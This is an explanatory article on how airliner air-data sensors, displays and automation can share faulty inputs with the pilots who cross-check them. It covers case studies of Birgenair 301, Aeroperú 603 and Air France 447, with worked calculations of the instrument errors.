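# When pilots and cockpit automation share the same faulty inputs

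## How aircraft sense their state and how crews cross-check it

Automation flies a modern airliner for most of a typical flight. It holds the altitude, sets the engine thrust and follows the route, while two pilots watch the instruments and take over if something goes wrong. Regulators rely on this arrangement when they certify a new aircraft. The manufacturer has to work out how serious each possible failure would be, and it may rate a failure as less serious if the crew can notice it and respond. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the manufacturer should verify that a warning reaches the crew, that pilots will recognise it, and that they have a reasonable chance of acting correctly in time. The safety analysis can then assume that the crew takes the correct action. That assumption can be wrong. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft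 crashed in 2018 and 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, voiced concern that the pilots had not responded as the hazard assessments assumed.

How well pilots can check the automation depends on where they get their information. In cloud or at night they know their speed and height only from instruments, many of which use the same sensors as the autopilot. The pilots and the automation can therefore rely on the same wrong number, a problem that recurs in a series of accidents, from Air New Zealand's 1979 crash into Mount Erebus in Antarctica to the 737 MAX crashes. People who review the work of AI systems face a similar problem when they see only what the system retrieved, measured or reported. In an aircraft, the outcome depends on what the sensors measure, where each measurement goes, and what else the pilots can compare it with.

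### What the sensors measure

Aircraft calculate speed and altitude from air pressure. A pitot tube, an open tube that faces forward, measures total pressure, which is the pressure of the still air plus the pressure created by the aircraft's motion. A static port, a small hole flush with the side of the fuselage, measures the still-air pressure alone. Airspeed is calculated from the difference between the two. Altitude is calculated from the static port's measurement alone, because air pressure falls with height. Pilots call these speed and altitude readings air data.

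Sea-level pressure changes with the weather, so crews have to set the altimeter to the local value, which air traffic control supplies. According to the *Flight Instruments* chapter of the FAA's handbook for pilots, one inch of mercury corresponds to about 1,000 feet of altitude. A setting that is 0.25 inches too high therefore makes the altimeter read about 250 feet too high.

Several instruments depend on one small hole, the static port. If dirt or ice blocks it, the altimeter sticks at the height where the blockage happened, the indicator for rate of climb or descent reads zero, and the airspeed reading becomes wrong as soon as the aircraft climbs or descends. A pilot who compared the altimeter with the climb indicator would find that they agreed, because both would be measuring the same trapped air.

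The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the airflow breaks away from the wing's upper surface and the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. A vane on the side of the nose turns to line up with the airflow, and its rotation gives the angle. The 737 MAX has two vanes, one on each side, according to the Indonesian investigators' report on the crash of Lion Air flight 610 (KNKT, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 2019). The Airbus A330 does not display the angle directly to its pilots, according to the French investigators' report on the loss of Air France flight 447 (BEA, *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009*, 2012). Instead, they get a stall warning that depends on the angle and, in some conditions, a marker on the speed scale.

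Attitude is how far the nose points above or below the horizon and how steeply the wings bank. An inertial unit measures it with gyroscopes, which sense rotation, and accelerometers, which sense changes in speed. The unit needs no outside air or radio signal. It also tracks position and speed over the ground by adding up accelerations from a known starting point, though its error grows with time. Satellite navigation uses the timing of radio signals to give a second estimate of position. Far from land it may be the only outside aid, and it is the only one BEA lists for the part of the Atlantic where flight 447 was lost.

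A radio altimeter bounces radio waves off the ground and times the echo to measure height above whatever is directly below, whereas a pressure altimeter measures height above sea level. Radio altimeters work only at low height, usually below about 2,500 feet.

### From probe to display, autopilot and warning

KNKT traced in detail how a 737 MAX produces the captain's airspeed reading. Air enters the captain's pitot probe, and an air data module converts its pressure into an electrical signal for the left air data inertial reference unit, a computer that also houses gyroscopes and accelerometers. This unit calculates airspeed and altitude from the total pressure from the probe, the static pressure from the captain's static ports, the outside temperature and the angle of attack from the left vane. It also corrects for airflow around the fuselage, which disturbs the pressure at the static ports.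 Because the calculation uses the angle of attack, a faulty vane can make the speed and altitude readings wrong even when every pressure sensor works. A display computer then shows the results on the captain's primary flight display. Each pilot has one of these screens in front of them, showing speed, altitude and attitude.

Other systems use the same calculation. The flight control computers use air data to run the autopilot and the flight director, a set of bars on the primary flight display that show the pilot where to point the aircraft. The autothrottle uses the speed to set engine thrust. A stall-warning computer combines air data with the angle of attack and, when it calculates that a stall is near, sets off the stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column. On the A330, according to BEA, the systems that use the calculated speed include the flight controls, engine management,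 the wing flaps and the ground proximity warning. A 737 captain who sees odd airspeed and altitude readings and feels the column shake might think these are three separate problems, though one faulty vane can cause them all.

The computers detect some faults themselves. When the reference unit marks its airspeed as invalid, an amber flag replaces the number on the screen. This works well when a sensor has clearly failed, but a sensor that keeps producing plausible wrong values is harder to detect, so designers duplicate the whole chain. On the 737 MAX, the first officer's probe and static ports supply a right-hand reference unit, and a third probe and further static ports supply the standby instruments. The display computers compare the left and right values. If the two airspeeds differ by more than 5 knots, or the two altitudes by more than 200 feet, for more than 5 seconds, a message appears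 on both pilots' screens.

Redundant instruments can share parts, so it takes some care to establish how independent they are. The A330 has three air-data computers, each with its own probes, plus a standby instrument that takes pressure directly from the tubes, so a computer fault cannot affect it. But the standby instrument shares its probes with the third computer, so the crew's four calculations of speed rely on three pitot tubes. Each vane on the 737 MAX contains two electrical sensors that measure its rotation independently, one for the stall warning and one for the air data. If one sensor fails, the other still works, but a bent vane makes both give the same wrong angle.

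With three chains, computers can also vote, meaning they compare redundant sensors and discard the one that differs. The A330's flight control computers normally use the median of the three speeds. When one speed strays too far from the others, the computers drop it and average the remaining two. This works as long as the outlier is the faulty one, but two sensors that fail in the same way can outvote a good third.

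The ground proximity warning system gives a spoken alarm when the aircraft comes dangerously close to terrain. It uses the radio altimeter, so it can sound even when the pressure altitude is badly wrong. But it is only partly independent of the other instruments. On the A330 it also uses the calculated airspeed, and newer versions depend on the navigation system because they compare the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map.

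### What the two pilots compare

At any moment one pilot is the pilot flying and the other is the pilot monitoring (older reports say "pilot not flying"). The pilot flying handles the aircraft and keeps that role when the autopilot is on. The pilot monitoring checks the flight and takes on jobs that would distract the pilot flying, such as talking to the airline. In *Flightpath Management* (2022), its guidance for airlines on procedures and training, the FAA makes both pilots responsible for watching the flight path and asks them to say so aloud when they swap roles, so that both know who is flying.

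The FAA describes monitoring as comparing what the instruments show with what the pilot expects the aircraft to be doing at that point, then acting on any difference. The pilot monitoring first calls out the deviation, then suggests a correction, and finally takes the controls if nothing happens. In one FAA example, the aircraft drifts slightly above its approach path and the pilot monitoring says so. Normally the pilot flying answers "correcting" and corrects the path. After two calls without a response, the pilot monitoring takes control and abandons the approach.

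All of this guards well against human lapses, such as selecting the wrong autopilot mode or forgetting to level off. It helps against a bad sensor only if the second pilot has different evidence, because two attentive pilots looking at the same faulty number will agree about it.

A cross-check compares two readings, or one pilot's reading and actions with the other's. To check the captain's airspeed, a crew can compare it with the first officer's display and the standby instrument. They can also check whether the speed fits the aircraft's attitude and engine thrust, since a given combination produces a roughly known speed. The FAA also recommends "reasonableness checks", in which pilots use rules of thumb to spot a number that cannot be right. When time is short, it suggests making a simpler and more conservative choice.

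Some of the most useful checks happen before the aircraft leaves the ground. The FAA's pilot handbook advises that the altimeter should agree with the airport's surveyed height to within 75 feet. The airspeed indicator should read zero when the aircraft is parked in calm air, then rise at a normal rate during the take-off run. These checks are useful because the surveyed height and the fact that the aircraft is parked are known independently of its sensors. Asking a controller for the aircraft's altitude is usually not an independent check, because the figure on the controller's screen comes from the aircraft's own altimeter system through a radio transmitter called a transponder. The position a controller sees can also come from the aircraft. BEA describes a form of tracking called "dependent", in which the aircraft calculates its position and sends it to the ground.

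### Shared inputs and independent checks

A shared input is a sensor, database or document that both the machine and the person checking it depend on. Sharing an input sometimes helps. For example, unusually cold air makes altimeters read too high, but altimeters in the same area with the same pressure setting should all be wrong by about the same amount, so aircraft can still keep their vertical distance from one another. They could still hit a mountain, however, because each aircraft is lower than its altimeter shows.

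A common-cause failure is one event that makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail together. The possibility of such failures makes redundancy less effective, according to *common cause failures* (2015), an entry in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary. Under the FAA's certification guidance, if a manufacturer cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the whole set counts as a single failure, and no single failure may be catastrophic. The agency also asks manufacturers to look for events that could damage both a system and its safeguard, such as the failure of a sensor that supplies several systems. Common-cause failures can also happen without shared equipment, as when ice crystals block three separate pitot tubes that share only their design and the cloud they are flying through.

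A check is independent if its evidence does not come from the thing being checked or from that thing's inputs. Whether a check qualifies depends on the fault. The first officer's airspeed is an independent check if an insect blocks the captain's probe, but a poor one in a cloud of ice crystals, which can block both pilots' probes at once. A radio altimeter does not use static pressure, so a blocked static port does not affect it, but it gives no reading at 35,000 feet.

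Independent evidence may also not help a crew, for different reasons. In some accidents, none existed. In others, the aircraft had the evidence but did not display it, or displayed it but the pilots did not believe it. Pilots have also trusted a second source that was itself wrong. These cases need different remedies, since adding a sensor does not help a crew that already distrusts a good one.

A simple calculation helps show how much a shared input can weaken a cross-check. The numbers are illustrative, and the FAA does not consider it currently feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. Suppose a machine errs once in 1,000 cases and the human checking it misses one error in ten. If the human's misses are unrelated to the cause of the error, one error gets through in every 10,000 cases.

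Now suppose that 30% of the machine's errors come from a shared input, and that this input misleads the human nine times in ten. For the other 70% the human still misses one in ten. The share of errors missed becomes

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34

or 34%, and 3.4 errors in 10,000 cases get through. The human is as careful as before, yet more than three times as many errors pass. The shared input accounts for 2.7 of the 3.4, so even a person who caught every other error would still let 2.7 through. Giving that person a separate source of evidence, good enough that they again missed only one error in ten, would bring the figure back down to 1.

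## Blocked air-data ports: Birgenair 301 and Aeroperú 603

In 1996 two Boeing 757s crashed into the sea within eight months of each other after something blocked the openings they used to measure air pressure. On the first, flown by the Turkish charter airline Birgenair, the blockage affected one pitot tube and so one pilot's speed display. On the second, flown by Aeroperú, it affected the static ports, which supply every speed display and every pressure altimeter. Because both aircraft were the same type, comparing the flights is a fair test of how much a crew benefits from good instruments they can still see.

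According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1996) to the FAA on the Birgenair crash, a 757 has three airspeed indicators: one for each pilot and a standby in the captain's clear view. Each has its own pitot tube and static ports. Each pilot also has a switch that replaces his air data with the other pilot's.

### Birgenair 301

The aircraft had stood for about 20 days at Puerto Plata in the Dominican Republic before it left for Frankfurt on the night of 6 February 1996. The official Dominican report, the Junta Investigadora de Accidentes Aéreos' *Final Aviation Accident Report Birgenair Flight ALW-301*, found that the airline had skipped the pressure-system check that Boeing recommended after a long stay on the ground. The investigators also believed that staff had left the pitot tubes uncovered. Mud or debris from a small insect probably blocked the captain's tube. Nobody recovered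 the tube from the seabed, so investigators inferred the blockage from the flight recorder, whose speeds matched Boeing's calculations for a blocked tube.

During the take-off run, the first officer called "eighty knots", a routine call that lets the pilots compare their airspeed readings. The captain answered "checked" and two seconds later said that his indicator was not working. Stopping from 80 knots would have taken 2,280 feet, and the runway was more than 10,000 feet long. The captain instead continued the take-off and asked the first officer to read out the speeds. Some 20 seconds after lift-off, he said that his indicator had started working.

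A pitot tube that becomes blocked on the ground traps air at ground-level pressure. The airspeed display depends on the difference between the pressure in the tube and the static pressure outside. On the runway the two are equal, so the display shows zero however fast the aircraft rolls. As the aircraft climbs, the static pressure falls while the trapped pressure stays the same, so the displayed speed rises with altitude, whatever the aircraft's actual speed.

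The size of the error is easy to work out for a standard atmosphere. Puerto Plata's runway is only 16 feet above the sea, so the trapped pressure is about 1,013.3 hectopascals. At 4,700 feet, roughly where the first warning messages appeared, the outside pressure is 852.6. The difference is 160.7, and the usual formula for airspeed turns it into knots:

V = 661.5 × √(5 × [(1 + 160.7 / 1,013.3)^(2/7) − 1]) ≈ 307 knots

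Here 661.5 knots is the speed of sound at sea level. The formula does not include the aircraft's actual speed, so the display would show 307 knots whether the aircraft was flying at 200 or 400. The formula gives 295 knots at 4,300 feet, 324 at 5,344 and 357 at 6,688. The captain's recorded speeds at those heights were 300, 327 and 352.

At 3,500 feet the captain engaged the centre autopilot, which took its speed from his side. The FAA's account of the accident, *Boeing 757-200*, explains that in the climb mode the crew had selected, engine thrust stays fixed and the autopilot controls speed by lowering the nose to accelerate and raising it to slow down. As the false speed rose, the autopilot raised the nose. The aircraft slowed but kept climbing, and the climb increased the false speed further. By 5,344 feet the nose was 15 degrees up. The captain's display showed 327 knots, and the first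 officer reported that his own showed 200 and was decreasing.

One of the aircraft's computers had already detected the disagreement. It compared the two pilots' airspeeds because some flight controls depend on them, and when they differed by 10 knots for 5 seconds, it displayed two messages, "RUDDER RATIO" and "MACH/SPD TRIM". Neither mentions a disagreement between airspeed readings. Boeing's manual required no action for one message and advised avoiding abrupt rudder movements for the other, and the NTSB found nothing in it explaining what the two meant together. The crew discussed the messages but did not work this out.

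The captain concluded that both pilots' speeds were wrong. He and the first officer then agreed that the "alternate" was correct, which the Junta took to mean the standby indicator. That indicator was working, but they did not use it. Nobody compared the three speeds or pressed the switch that would have given both the captain's display and the autopilot the first officer's correct data. The captain suggested that such oddities were normal after a long time on the ground and had the crew check circuit breakers.

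At 6,688 feet the overspeed warning sounded. It used the same false speed as the captain's display, so it was not independent evidence that the aircraft was flying too fast. The captain said the warning did not matter and had its circuit breaker pulled. Twenty-four seconds after the overspeed warning began, the stick shaker started, warning of a stall. This warning was correct because it was based on angle of attack, which a blocked pitot tube does not affect.

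The two warnings call for opposite responses, since a pilot flying too fast reduces thrust, whereas a pilot about to stall lowers the nose and adds thrust. The crew cut the thrust at about the time the shaker began and restored it five seconds later. The nose rose to 21 degrees, the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft stalled. The relief captain, seated behind the other two pilots, twice said "ADI", the name of the attitude display. The investigators thought he was urging them to lower the nose. Less than 90 seconds after the shaker started, the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

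### Aeroperú 603

The Aeroperú aircraft had just been repaired and polished in Lima. Cleaners normally tape over the static ports to keep polish out, and this time the tape stayed on. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (November 1996) reports that salvage crews found masking tape on all three ports on the left side. Peter Ladkin (1996), writing as the evidence emerged, noted that nobody had recovered the right-hand ports. Those ports may not matter much to the explanation, because each of the three systems has a port on both sides, joined by a tube, so tape on the left alone would degrade all three. This was a common-cause failure, in which a single cleaning job disabled both the main instruments and their backup.

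The captain missed the tape during his preflight inspection. According to James Albright (2025), a pilot who publishes accident case studies, the ports are about 15 feet above the ground and the tape was the same colour as the surrounding metal.

The blocked ports seem to have leaked, since a complete seal would have frozen the altimeters. The NTSB explains that with a partial blockage, the trapped pressure follows the outside pressure with a delay, so altitude and speed both read too low in a climb and too high in a descent. This made the fault harder to recognise, because the readings moved in the right direction and at times looked reasonable.

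Aeroperú 603 took off just after half past midnight on 2 October 1996, into low cloud and then darkness over the Pacific. Within seconds the first officer said that all the altimeters were stuck. A windshear alarm sounded in calm air. The crew declared an emergency and turned back. They also tried the alternate air data, the step that could have saved Birgenair 301. The readings improved for a while, and both pilots agreed that they were all right. But the alternate source also depended on taped ports, and when the captain later switched his display, his altimeter readings got worse.

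The errors became very large during the descent. At impact, the captain's instruments showed about 9,500 feet and 450 knots. Both readings are consistent with air trapped in the static lines at the pressure of 9,500 feet, about 710 hectopascals. At sea level, the airspeed calculation would then have subtracted about 300 hectopascals too little, and an aircraft flying at 250 knots, roughly its actual speed when it hit the water, would have shown about 470. If so, both errors had the same source, and comparing the speed with the altitude would not have given the pilots an independent check.

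### The controller's altitude

The crew looked outside the cockpit for help. In the transcript that Albright reproduces, the first officer asked the controller to confirm that they were at 4,000 feet, and the controller did. The controller's figures also closely matched the altimeters later, when both showed 12,000 feet and then about 10,000.

The altitude that the Lima controller gave the crew of Aeroperú 603 matched their cockpit reading because it came from the aircraft's own transponder, which was sending the same wrong measurement from the static ports. The crew of Lion Air 610 also asked a controller for their altitude in 2018.

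The controller's speed figures came from radar, which measures how fast an aircraft's position moves across the ground and doesn't depend on air pressure. Late in the flight the crew read 370 knots and the controller gave them 220. Wind makes ground speed and airspeed differ, but only a headwind of 150 knots or more would have explained that gap. The controller was therefore giving the crew an independent check of speed but a worthless check of altitude, both from the same screen. The crew couldn't tell from the radio which figure was independent, and they had more reason to trust the altitude because it agreed with their own instruments.

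In the last exchange, less than a minute before the first impact, the first officer asked for the altitude again, and the controller gave 9,700 feet "according to presentation". The first officer replied that they had a terrain warning. The aircraft struck the water, bounced a few hundred feet into the air, rolled over and crashed. All 70 people on board died.

### True warnings that the crew doubted

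The radio altimeters, the ground proximity warning and the stall warning did not depend on the static ports and were giving good information. Tests after the accident found all three in working order, according to SKYbrary's *B752, en-route, vicinity Chancay Peru, 1996*, a summary of the official Peruvian report.

The first "too low, terrain" alerts came more than eight minutes before the impact and sounded 22 times in 45 seconds. The captain took them to be false because they contradicted the altimeter, which the controller had by then corroborated several times. Albright suggests another reason, that the pilots knew they were over the sea and did not expect a terrain alert there. The alert also works over water, because it depends on height above the surface below and water reflects radio waves well. Once they were low enough, the pilots could have read their height from the radio altimeter,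 but the transcript has no sign that they did.

The captain did not believe the stick shaker either. When the first officer said they were stalling, the captain called it "fictitious". This was reasonable given the information he had. The engines were idling, the speed brakes were out, and his instruments showed a steady altitude of 9,500 feet and a high speed. An aircraft stalling with idle engines would lose height. But the altitude reading was false, so he had false evidence against a warning that was correct.

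The noise of the alarms made all of this worse. AVweb's *Aeroperu 603 (Boeing 757)* lists a two-tone overspeed alarm that began 18 seconds before the first stall warning and continued to the end of the recording. By then the crew had already received a false windshear alarm and repeated rudder ratio and Mach trim messages. Several false alarms in twenty minutes gave the pilots some reason to doubt the next one.

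### How much the shared input explains

At Birgenair, the shared input explains the autopilot's behaviour and the captain's early belief that his indicator had recovered, but not the crash. The Junta counted five speed indications in the cockpit, four of them sound. These were the three airspeed indicators and a ground-speed figure on each pilot's screen. When the overspeed warning sounded at a displayed airspeed of 352 knots, the ground speed was 199. The investigators judged that the aircraft could have recovered completely if the crew had lowered the nose then. They gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to recognise the stick shaker as a stall warning and respond to it. They saw weak knowledge of the aircraft's systems, poor training and a lack of teamwork as underlying factors. Birgenair's manual gave nose angles and thrust settings for flying with unreliable airspeed, but none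 of the three pilots mentioned it.

A simple majority would have shown which airspeed was right, since the first officer's airspeed, the standby and the ground speeds were consistent with one another. However, the captain had only seconds to think, and two conflicting airspeeds alone do not show which is correct.

On Aeroperú 603, trusting the majority of the altitude sources would have given the wrong answer. Three altimeters and the controller agreed on about 9,700 feet, while a radio altimeter and the ground proximity alarm indicated that the aircraft was much lower. The first four all relied on the same blocked ports, but to recognize this the crew had to know where each figure came from and remember it at night with several alarms sounding. The shared input therefore explains much more of this accident than of Birgenair 301, though still not all of it. The attitude displays worked, as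 the first officer noticed, and so did the engine instruments. The Peruvian investigators cited the tape that neither the maintenance staff nor the crew detected, the captain's failure to act on the ground proximity warnings and the radio altimeters, and the first officer's failure to press him harder about them. The first officer was nearly right about both the stall and the terrain, but he lacked a reason to disregard the altitude that the controller kept confirming.

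### What the investigators recommended

After Birgenair, the NTSB wanted the 757 to give a proper caution when it detected a false airspeed, as the MD-11 and the Fokker 100 already did when their speed readings disagreed. It also asked for manuals that explained what the two cryptic messages meant when they appeared together, a procedure for identifying the bad indicator and switching away from it, and simulator practice with a blocked pitot tube. The Junta made much the same requests and added training in teamwork.

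The NTSB sent its letter at the end of May, four months before the Aeroperú crash. Its proposals would have helped the Aeroperú crew less than the Birgenair crew. The same two messages appeared repeatedly on the Aeroperú flight, so the two pilots' airspeed readings presumably differed by 10 knots or more at times, and the proposed caution would probably have come on. It could have warned the pilots not to trust their airspeed indicators. But they would then have needed to find a reliable source and switch to it, and none of the pressure instruments was reliable.

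The Peruvian investigators' 34 recommendations, as SKYbrary lists them, deal more directly with a total loss of air data. The investigators asked Aeroperú for a procedure for flying with no valid altitude, more reliance on the radio altimeter and compulsory evasive action after a terrain alarm. They asked Boeing to prevent contradictory alarms and to emphasize flying by attitude and engine power, which requires no air-pressure readings. Albright puts the usual initial climb at 10 to 15 degrees nose-up with take-off thrust, which keeps the aircraft flying while the crew works out what has failed. Some later aircraft also have backup speed displays. The investigators also recommended that controllers do exercises in the pilot's role to learn which of their answers could mislead a crew.

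The NTSB focused on the tape and asked the FAA to require standard, highly conspicuous covers with warning flags whenever anyone needed to cover a static port. McDonnell Douglas and Airbus had already designed such covers, and at least one American airline attached a coloured streamer to the tape it used.

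## Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was lost over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 after ice crystals blocked its pitot tubes. Its computers rejected the false speeds within seconds and left the pilots to fly the aircraft, whereas the autopilot of Birgenair 301 had followed a false speed until that aircraft stalled. One of the Air France pilots raised the nose and kept it up until the aircraft stalled. By then two of the three speed measurements had recovered.

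The flight was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Shortly after 02:00 UTC, the captain went to rest and left two copilots to cross the intertropical convergence zone, a belt of storms near the equator. The pilot flying, in the right-hand seat, had 2,936 hours of experience, and the pilot monitoring, who had taken the captain's seat on the left, had 6,547. They were cruising at 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud.

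### Ice in all three pitot tubes

Electric heaters normally keep pitot tubes free of ice, but ice crystals at high altitude can overwhelm them. The crystals bounce off the outside of a tube but can enter its opening. If they arrive faster than the heater can melt them and the drain holes can clear them, they form a barrier inside, and the measured pressure drops towards that of the still air. The speed reading then falls sharply, whereas the trapped air in Birgenair's tube had made it rise. According to the BEA, such blockages usually clear within a minute or two.

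On flight 447, the three airspeed readings began to fall within about four seconds of one another, and the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The error also affected other readings, because an A330-200 corrects its static pressure by an amount that depends on Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound), which is calculated using measurements from the pitot tubes. In a BEA example at 35,000 feet, icing cuts the measured Mach number from 0.8 to 0.3. The displayed airspeed falls from 272 knots to 97, and the displayed altitude falls by about 300 feet although the aircraft has not descended.

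In the same example, the calculated true airspeed (speed through the surrounding air) drops from 461 knots to 182. Ground speed stays at 431 knots because it comes from the inertial unit. The computer treats the difference between the two as wind, so a 30-knot headwind becomes a 249-knot tailwind. A pilot who noticed such a wind would have had good reason to doubt the airspeed. The false loss of altitude was less obviously wrong. On flight 447 it was about 330 feet on the right-hand display, and BEA thinks the pilot flying may have pulled the nose up partly to regain that altitude.

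### A handover without an explanation

Besides comparing the three speeds, the A330's flight control computers react if the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second. The designers added this monitor for events such as icing in several pitot tubes. On flight 447 it triggered almost at once, and the computers changed from "normal law" to "alternate law", two sets of rules for turning a pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Normal law limits the angle of attack, so the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Alternate law has no such limit and leaves the pilot with a stall warning. The autopilot disconnected at about the same time, and the autothrust a few seconds later, leaving the engines at their last setting.

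This handover did not in itself put the aircraft in danger. BEA simulated about the first 50 seconds without pilot input. The simulated aircraft gradually rolled left, but its pitch and altitude changed little.

An A330 lists faults on a central screen called ECAM, usually with the steps for dealing with them. The messages on flight 447 covered the loss of the autopilot, the autothrust and normal law, but none showed that the computers had rejected the airspeed readings, so the crew had to work out what had happened. One line gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which BEA thought could lead a crew to see flying too fast as the main danger.

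Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the pilot monitoring said "we've lost the speeds", and the pilot flying made a similar remark. But neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, in which pilots switch off the automatic systems and set a known pitch and thrust. Instead, the pilot monitoring read out ECAM messages and turned on the wing anti-icing. BEA concluded that the messages probably looked like a growing number of separate failures, since nothing on the screen linked them to the airspeed. All three pilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous year or so, but that exercise produced no ECAM messages.

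### The climb and the stall

While his colleague read the messages, the pilot flying corrected a roll with large stick movements and also pulled back. Within ten seconds the nose was 11 degrees up. BEA attributed the first pull to surprise, an unfamiliar control law and a lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude, but found it much harder to explain why he kept pulling back. The pilot monitoring saw they were climbing and told him several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but never enough to stop the climb. On an A330, one pilot cannot easily see the other's sidestick inputs, and the pilot monitoring probably thought the correction was under way. He went back to looking for the fault.

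A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was at about 37,500 feet. The pilot flying applied full thrust but kept making nose-up inputs. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, stalled and began to fall. When the captain came back, it was at about 35,000 feet, the same altitude as when he left, but descending at roughly 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the sea less than three minutes later, killing everyone on board.

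Counting from the autopilot's disconnection, the speeds and the two cues most closely tied to them changed as follows.

| Seconds | Speeds | Flight director bars | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | All three fall | Vanish after 3 seconds | Two bursts, each under a second |
| 12–41 | Left side correct from 31, right side by 41 at the latest | Come and go; for ten seconds the target is a climb of 6,000 feet per minute | Silent |
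| 41–46 | Left and right correct, third still wrong | Return with a target of 1,400 feet per minute | Silent |
| 46–100 | Third correct from about 61 | Present until 95 | Continuous |
| 100–263 | Invalid at times because of the stall | Mostly absent | Restarts ten times |

### Flight director bars that came back by themselves

The computers need valid speeds from at least two of the three sources to calculate the flight director's instructions. Without two valid speeds, the flight director's bars disappear from the pilots' displays, but the flight director stays switched on. The bars return automatically about a second after two sources match again. Two iced-up tubes can also give matching speeds, so the bars can return while the speeds are still wrong.

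Before the icing, the flight director bars had guided the pilots to hold the cruising altitude. When the bars returned, they guided the pilots towards a rate of climb, and neither pilot called out the change. For part of the time, following the bars would have meant lowering the nose. But four seconds before the continuous stall warning, they reappeared and indicated slightly nose-up. BEA found that after this they could have led the pilot flying to hold about 12.5 degrees nose-up. The stall-warning procedure for take-off uses the same figure, so it may have seemed familiar to him. BEA thought the bars probably influenced him, though a flight recorder cannot show where a pilot was looking.

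The unreliable-airspeed procedure guards against this by having the crew turn the flight directors off. Air France had divided Airbus's procedure into an emergency manoeuvre and a longer checklist. A crew that did not think the flight was in danger could go straight to the checklist, which had no reminder to turn off the automatic systems.

### A stall warning that depended on speed

The A330's stall warning depends on the pitot tubes as well as the angle-of-attack vanes, unlike the stick shaker on Birgenair 301. The pitot tubes affect the warning in two ways, and both mattered on flight 447.

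The angle of attack that sets off the stall warning varies with Mach number. At Mach 0.8 it is only about 1.5 degrees above the normal cruising angle, but at low Mach numbers it is much larger. The computers use the highest valid Mach number of the three. When all three Pitot tubes iced up, even the highest was far too low, and the threshold jumped to about 10 degrees. The early warnings therefore sounded for only about 1.3 seconds in total, while BEA's reconstruction implies that they should have lasted about five. The pilot monitoring asked "What is that?", which BEA took to mean that he did not think the warning was relevant.

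The stall warning also depended on measured airspeed. It uses angle-of-attack vanes, which need enough airflow to line up properly, so to avoid false alarms the A330 treats the vanes as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots. During flight 447's fall, the angle of attack exceeded 40 degrees and air no longer flowed straight into the pitot tubes. The measured speeds fell below the limit, and the warning stopped after 54 seconds, just after the captain had returned to the cockpit, although the aircraft was still deeply stalled.

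About half a minute later, the pilot flying lowered the nose. The angle of attack decreased, the measured speeds became valid and the stall warning started again. To a pilot who relied on the warning, lowering the nose would have seemed to cause the stall, although it was the only way to recover. BEA counted ten restarts and found that two of them coincided with nose-up inputs. The recordings do not establish that the pilot flying reasoned this way.

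### Evidence the pilots still had

The icing was brief. The left-hand speed was wrong for 29 of the 263 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the impact, so the pilot monitoring had a correct speed in front of him for a time, although he had just watched that display fail. The right-hand source also recovered, five seconds before the continuous stall warning, but the pilot flying did not see it because the pilot monitoring, apparently trying to give him better data, had switched the pilot flying's display to the third source, which was still wrong. The third source recovered about 15 seconds into the stall warning, and all three speeds then agreed at around 185 knots. The stall made them invalid again about half a minute later.

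Pitch and engine thrust readings were available throughout. The altimeters were usable apart from a temporary error of about 300 feet. Late in the descent, the pilot flying said they were about to reach 10,000 feet.

The attitude display could not show the stall directly. At impact the nose was 16 degrees above the horizon, which would be normal just after take-off. The aircraft was moving forwards at 107 knots and downwards at almost exactly the same speed, so its path sloped down at about 45 degrees and the angle of attack was very large. The pilots had no display of that angle, and the marker on the speed scale that normally indicates it indirectly disappears when the flight control computers reject the speed readings.

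The pilot flying seems to have suspected that they were going too fast. Fifty-one seconds after the continuous stall warning began, he said he had the impression they "have speed", then reduced the thrust to idle. A few seconds later he tried to extend the speedbrakes. BEA listed several cues that could have misled him, including the noise of the air, the vibration of the stalling wing, and an arrow on the speed scale that shows the speed predicted ten seconds ahead. When the ice cleared, the measured speed jumped, and the computer treated the jump as acceleration. The arrow therefore pointed to a higher speed around when the stall warning began, although the aircraft was slowing down.

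Neither pilot mentioned the stall warning. They may have heard it and disbelieved it, but BEA could not rule out that they never registered it. An alert for leaving the selected altitude had sounded for 34 of the preceding 46 seconds, and studies of attention suggest that people under a heavy workload can miss a rare alarm that conflicts with what they see.

### How earlier crews coped

To find out whether another crew would have done the same, the BEA examined thirteen earlier cases in which A330s and the closely related A340s had lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected in every one. The longest continuous loss of readings was three minutes and twenty seconds, far longer than the loss of the left-hand reading on flight 447. All the aircraft stayed within their safe limits. Apart from five deliberate descents, including one of 3,500 feet, their altitude varied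 by no more than about 1,000 feet.

However, BEA found no sign in any of the thirteen cases that the crews had carried out the procedure's memory items, the steps pilots must know by heart. None tried to set the prescribed 5 degrees of pitch. Four crews did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed, and two of these blamed the angle-of-attack readings. In two cases, crews re-engaged an autopilot while two speeds agreed but were wrong. In another two, the autothrust never disconnected and engine power swung between 48% and 100%, so Airbus automation did not always disconnect when it received bad data, as it had on flight 447.

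The stall warning sounded in nine of the thirteen cases. BEA could explain every activation by the low threshold at cruise Mach number, combined with alternate law and turbulence, so the warnings were working as designed. But when BEA compared crews' accounts of seventeen events, some of them among the thirteen, it found that many pilots thought the warning did not fit the situation. Some also saw no point in a procedure for "unreliable" airspeed when they were sure the speed was wrong.

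One further case was closer to flight 447. In 2003, after at least two pitot tubes iced up on an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM, both pilots first pulled back, much as the crew of flight 447 did, and one moved his stick as far as it would go. When the stall warning sounded, they pushed forward so hard that loose objects would have floated, then continued to make large corrections. The sequence lasted four minutes, and the nose reached 13 degrees up, but the altitude varied by less than 600 feet, so the crew escaped.

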